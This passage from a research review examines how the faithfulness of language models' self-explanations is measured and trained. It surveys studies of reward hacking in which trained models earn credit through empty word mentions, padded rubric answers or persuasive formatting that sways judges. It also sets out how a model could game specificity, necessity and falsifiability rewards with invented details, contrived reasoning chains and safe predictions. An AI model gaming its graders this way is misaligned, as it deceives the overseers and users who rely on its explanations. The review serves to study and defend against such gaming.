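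Their remedy is a measure called F-AUROC. They ask the model for explanations under five length instructions, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one setting that gives no instruction. For each setting, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of harmless words mentioned, then measure the area under the outer boundary of the points. An uninformative model scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Together, the two conditions in the table would score about 0.85, however rare the influential words were.

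They tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of three sets of questions about common sense and inference. Every measure tended to rise with the models' accuracy. F-AUROC, which they calculated only for the 41 models trained to follow instructions, followed accuracy most closely. The phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in an older correlational score that uses the model's probabilities, but the Counterfactual Test for only 9%. The two kinds of test gave very different results even though nobody had trained these models to game either one.

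A proof that a score is at most 0-gameable rules out only strategies that carry no information about influence. A model could still mention whichever words a sensible person would consider important. If its answers are usually sensible, those mentions will correlate with influence even if its explanations aren't based on how it reached those answers. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the trend with accuracy. The inserted words are always adjectives and adverbs, and the scoring program checks only whether the word appears. A model could therefore do well by listing adjectives, and an explanation that said "this word is irrelevant" would count as mentioning the word.

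### Training on a consistency score

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, trained models on a score of this general kind and then checked a separate outcome. Their models judged whether hotel and product reviews were truthful or deceptive. In their opening example, GPT-4 cites a review's very positive language both when explaining why it is truthful and when explaining why it is deceptive. Popper objected to Adler's theory because it, too, gave the same explanation for opposite cases.

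To measure how well an explanation separates the two verdicts, Zhao and Daumé adapt an idea from statistics called weight of evidence, which is how far a piece of evidence shifts the odds. If q is the question, a is the model's answer and e is its explanation, then

C(e) = log [P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(not a | q)]

Suppose a model is 80% sure that a review is truthful, which is odds of 4 to 1. If adding its explanation to the prompt raises this to 95%, or 19 to 1, the score is log(19/4), or about 1.56 with natural logarithms. If the explanation lowers it to 60%, the score is about −0.98.

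Between 62% and 86% of explanations scored below zero, depending on the model. Zhao and Daumé go too far in concluding that these explanations must be unfaithful. An explanation that accurately repeats evidence the model has already taken into account should score about zero, since it adds nothing new. These models had also been trained to give verdicts without any analysis, and had become very accurate at it. Almost any unfamiliar text in the prompt might make such a model slightly less confident.

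For each review, they sampled 80 explanations and trained the model to prefer high-scoring ones to low-scoring ones. The consistency score rose by between 43.1% and 292.3%. To check faithfulness, they had a student model learn from 10 or 20 of the first model's answers and explanations, then predict that model's answers to new reviews without seeing explanations. Students that learned from explanations written after the training performed 1.5 to 9.7 points better than students that learned from explanations written before it.

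The 292% and the 9.7 are in different units, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the gain was gaming. The 9.7 is a difference in F1, a measure of accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100, and the student in that case went from 75.5 to 85.2. The 292% is a relative change in a logarithm that can be zero or negative. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 would be a 200% gain and going from 5.0 to 5.2 a 4% gain, although the odds change by the same factor in both.

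The score has an obvious loophole, since a sentence like "this review is clearly truthful" would probably push the model towards its answer without explaining anything. But a student that already has the answer learns nothing more from such a sentence, and the students improved in all six comparisons. The training therefore probably did more than teach models to state their answers.

### Training on mentions

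*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, directly on whether mention and influence agree. A model earns a reward of 1 when they agree (E = I) and 0 otherwise. Half of the training examples contained an influential insertion, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn an average reward of 0.5 and have a correlation of zero. The insertions were random words for some models and somebody's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A," for others. The scores below are phi-CCT before and after training.

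| Insertion and model | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random word, Llama | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Random word, Qwen | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Opinion, Llama | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Opinion, Qwen | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The transfer to new tasks that Cheah and colleagues describe as consistent appears in their figures only for opinions. With random words, both models score close to zero on the new tasks. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion is also weak. The text reports a score of 0.178 for a Llama model trained on random words and tested on opinions, but the results table gives 0.057 for that direction and 0.178 for the reverse.

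Opinions may transfer better because a model could follow the simple rule "mention the opinion if my answer agrees with it". The rule would usually be right because the suggested answer was always wrong and the model wrote its explanation after settling on an answer. It would also work on any task, and a reader with no access to the model could apply it. The resulting disclosures would still be true and useful, but they wouldn't show that the model had learned to detect what influences it.

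Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models gamed the scores through copying or through length. They measured copying by counting the distinct words that an explanation shares with the prompt and dividing by the explanation's length. This ratio didn't rise significantly when the model correctly mentioned an influential insertion, so the models hadn't learned to repeat the question. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The researchers call this risk-averse, because a shorter text has fewer chances to mention a harmless word, and they warn that it may leave out context that people need.

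Neither check catches an explanation that mentions the inserted word without saying how it affected the answer. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and cuts to the chase, and the model has to choose what Remy will want to do next. It originally chose giving directions in an organized fashion. After the experimenters inserted the word "tutorially" into that option, it switched to making sure the directions were accurate. One trained model explained that Remy would want to be concise and wouldn't worry about whether the directions were accurate or organized in a "tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains the word, even though it doesn't connect the word to the change of answer and contradicts the new answer.

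Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential insertions only once, before training. As a model's decisions change during training, these labels can become outdated, but the reward still depends on them. They acknowledge that some of the gains may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels, and they didn't measure how much the decisions or the models' accuracy changed.

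Doi and colleagues avoided the problem of empty mentions by testing whether the word named in an explanation affected the model's answer. They found the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer, trained the model to name that word, and then tested new explanations by blanking out the named word and running the model again. On the sentiment of short messages, the share of explanations that passed rose from 0.120 to 0.300 for the smaller of their two models. That is better than it looks, because even the explanations they constructed for training passed only 0.342 of the time, since no single word decides the answer in most messages. On news topics, however, the same model's score fell from 0.248 to 0.199.

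### Length, confidence and form

When a judge grades an explanation by reading it, a model can raise the grade without changing what the explanation claims. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple way to add headings, bold type and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of five LLM judges preferred the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers preferred it 57% of the time on average.

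Confidence has a similar effect. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a Llama model rated 7 of 11 confident job interviews as showing at least basic technical competence, but only 2 of 11 hedged ones. The sample is small, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites other work in which judges penalized expressions of uncertainty and gave higher scores to text that appealed to authority, even when their instructions warned against this. This is particularly bad for grading self-explanations, because a grader should reward sentences like "I may also have been influenced by the applicant's address."

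Better judges help, but they can still be misled. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that the presence of fluent reasoning is enough to sway weak judges, while strong judges are more selective but still fall for well-made, misleading reasoning. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges working on questions about images changed their verdicts when only the accompanying explanation changed. Access to evidence doesn't always prevent this. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge confirmed for itself that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still failed the work because of a false note from a supposed expert.

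### What models learn from rubrics

Rubrics replace an overall impression with a list of specific requirements, so they might seem harder to game. Developers now often train models on such lists, with an LLM judge checking each item. Experiments with this method mostly concern medical and scientific answers rather than self-explanations, but grading explanations by rubric would involve the same procedure.

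Sometimes the judge gives credit for content that isn't in the response. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 responses and had a language model delete whatever satisfied a particular requirement, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the awards it had given to the intact responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. In one case, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, and a judge gave credit for the remark that guidelines differ between regions.

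Training makes such errors more common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked its work with a panel of three stronger models. Among the medical requirements that the judge had newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

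But even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward a worse answer. After training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. They call this a plausible but unproven cause of the decline.

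*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies a more specific cause: rubrics usually add up points. After training, a small Qwen model's coverage of medical rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

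The incentive to game the score was visible before any training. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing the answer changed the reward by about 1 point. A model can therefore omit the main point and more than recover the lost reward by adding minor ones.

### Gaming each criterion: an analysis

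These experiments trained models on mentions, consistency and rubrics, not on specificity, necessity or falsifiability. The analysis below is therefore an attempt to work out how a model might game each of those last three criteria if it were the reward.

Grading for **specificity** encourages invented detail. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and explains that the applicant's income of $41,350 was $650 below the limit for people with two dependants. This explanation fits hardly anyone else, so it would pass if a judge were asked whether it would suit another case, even if the bank had no such limit. Most invented details are harder for a reader to check than this one, and the 7.3 points for naming an item suggest that rubric judges already reward them. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges with false answers of this type, such as one that cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov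 et al." for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%.

Rewarding **necessity** to the answer encourages needlessly fragile chains of thought. A model that has already settled on 7 could write "start with 3, add 2, add 2" and read its answer off the total. Deleting any step would change the answer, and no single step would be enough to produce it. Basu and Chakraborty's score rewards both properties, so this chain gets a perfect 1 even though its steps have nothing to do with the question. A model could also learn to change its answer whenever its reasoning looks edited, which would make every step appear necessary.

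More ordinary training would also do damage. Self-checks back up other steps, so a model could improve its score by no longer checking its work. Grading necessity to the explanation avoids this problem. But when an answer is overdetermined, it would reward a model for leaving out true reasons, as would the length penalty in hv(E).

A model can game **falsifiability** by making safe predictions. "I would have refused this applicant if she had had no income, no guarantor and three defaults" is easy to test and almost certainly true, but anyone could have predicted it. Rewarding explanations for the number of tests they pass would produce many predictions like this, while rewarding them for taking risks, without checking the results, would produce bold and false ones. A model can also fill in a form that asks for predictions without predicting any better, as happened with Ning and colleagues'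 six-field cards.

One remedy is to pay only for information that a predictor didn't already have:

reward = log₂ P(result | explanation) − log₂ P(result | no explanation)

If a predictor already considers a refusal 98% likely, an explanation can gain at most 0.03 bits for predicting it. If the explanation raises the probability of a surprising result from 30% to 90%, it gains about 1.6 bits when the result occurs and loses about 2.8 bits when it doesn't. Such an explanation therefore improves its average score only if the result occurs more than about 64% of the time. This scoring follows the same principle as the gain Mayne and colleagues measure, but it also penalizes misplaced confidence.

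### Which defences help

Choosing the tests after the explanation is fixed prevents a model from tailoring the explanation to them, but only if the model can't predict what kind of test is coming. If every test inserts an adjective, a model can learn to mention adjectives. The weak transfer between random words and opinions suggests that graders should keep some types of test out of training entirely. They should also draw the tests at random from a large pool.

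Fan and Yoon use a related defence. Before training, they write multiple-choice questions about facts that a good response should contain, and discard any that a small reader model can answer without the response. During training, the reader has to answer from the response alone, so general assurances get no credit. They also pair each prompt with one in which a relevant fact is different, such as a patient's age, and score each response against the requirements for its own prompt. Their full method raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6.0 to 20.4 points compared with ordinary rubric training, but it combines several changes, and the gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

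Swapping in an explanation from another case, as Ning and colleagues do with their donor explanations, is a good defence against generic text. It is less effective against invented detail, because a false explanation full of the applicant's own figures will easily score higher than one written for somebody else. The result is also misleading if the two explanations imply different answers, since the applicant's own explanation may score higher just by revealing the answer. A fairer donor would come from a similar case with the same answer but a different cause.

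Length penalties help when a score counts mentions, which is why Doi and colleagues fix the number of words. They help much less when the rubric rewards the wrong things. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, cutting the trained model's answers by 42% barely changed its score on the physicians' criteria. The model recovered about a third of the loss when the scoring was changed so that the same criteria earned points only in groups, with every criterion in a group required. A fuller version of this method raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

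For self-explanations, the best defence is to run the model again, because the wording of an explanation can't change what the model does with a different input. The invented income limit is disproved when someone enters an income of $42,100 and the program still refuses the loan. The measurement also has to cover what the explanation claims. Cheah and colleagues measured influence by running the model, but they determined what the explanation claimed by searching for a word, and the search let "tutorially" through.

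Training can also make explanations match decisions by changing the decisions. A bank's program could score perfectly by approving loans on income alone and explaining every decision by income. Its explanations would be specific, testable and true, but its decisions would be less accurate than before. Anyone who trains on such a score therefore has to measure the accuracy of the decisions as well.
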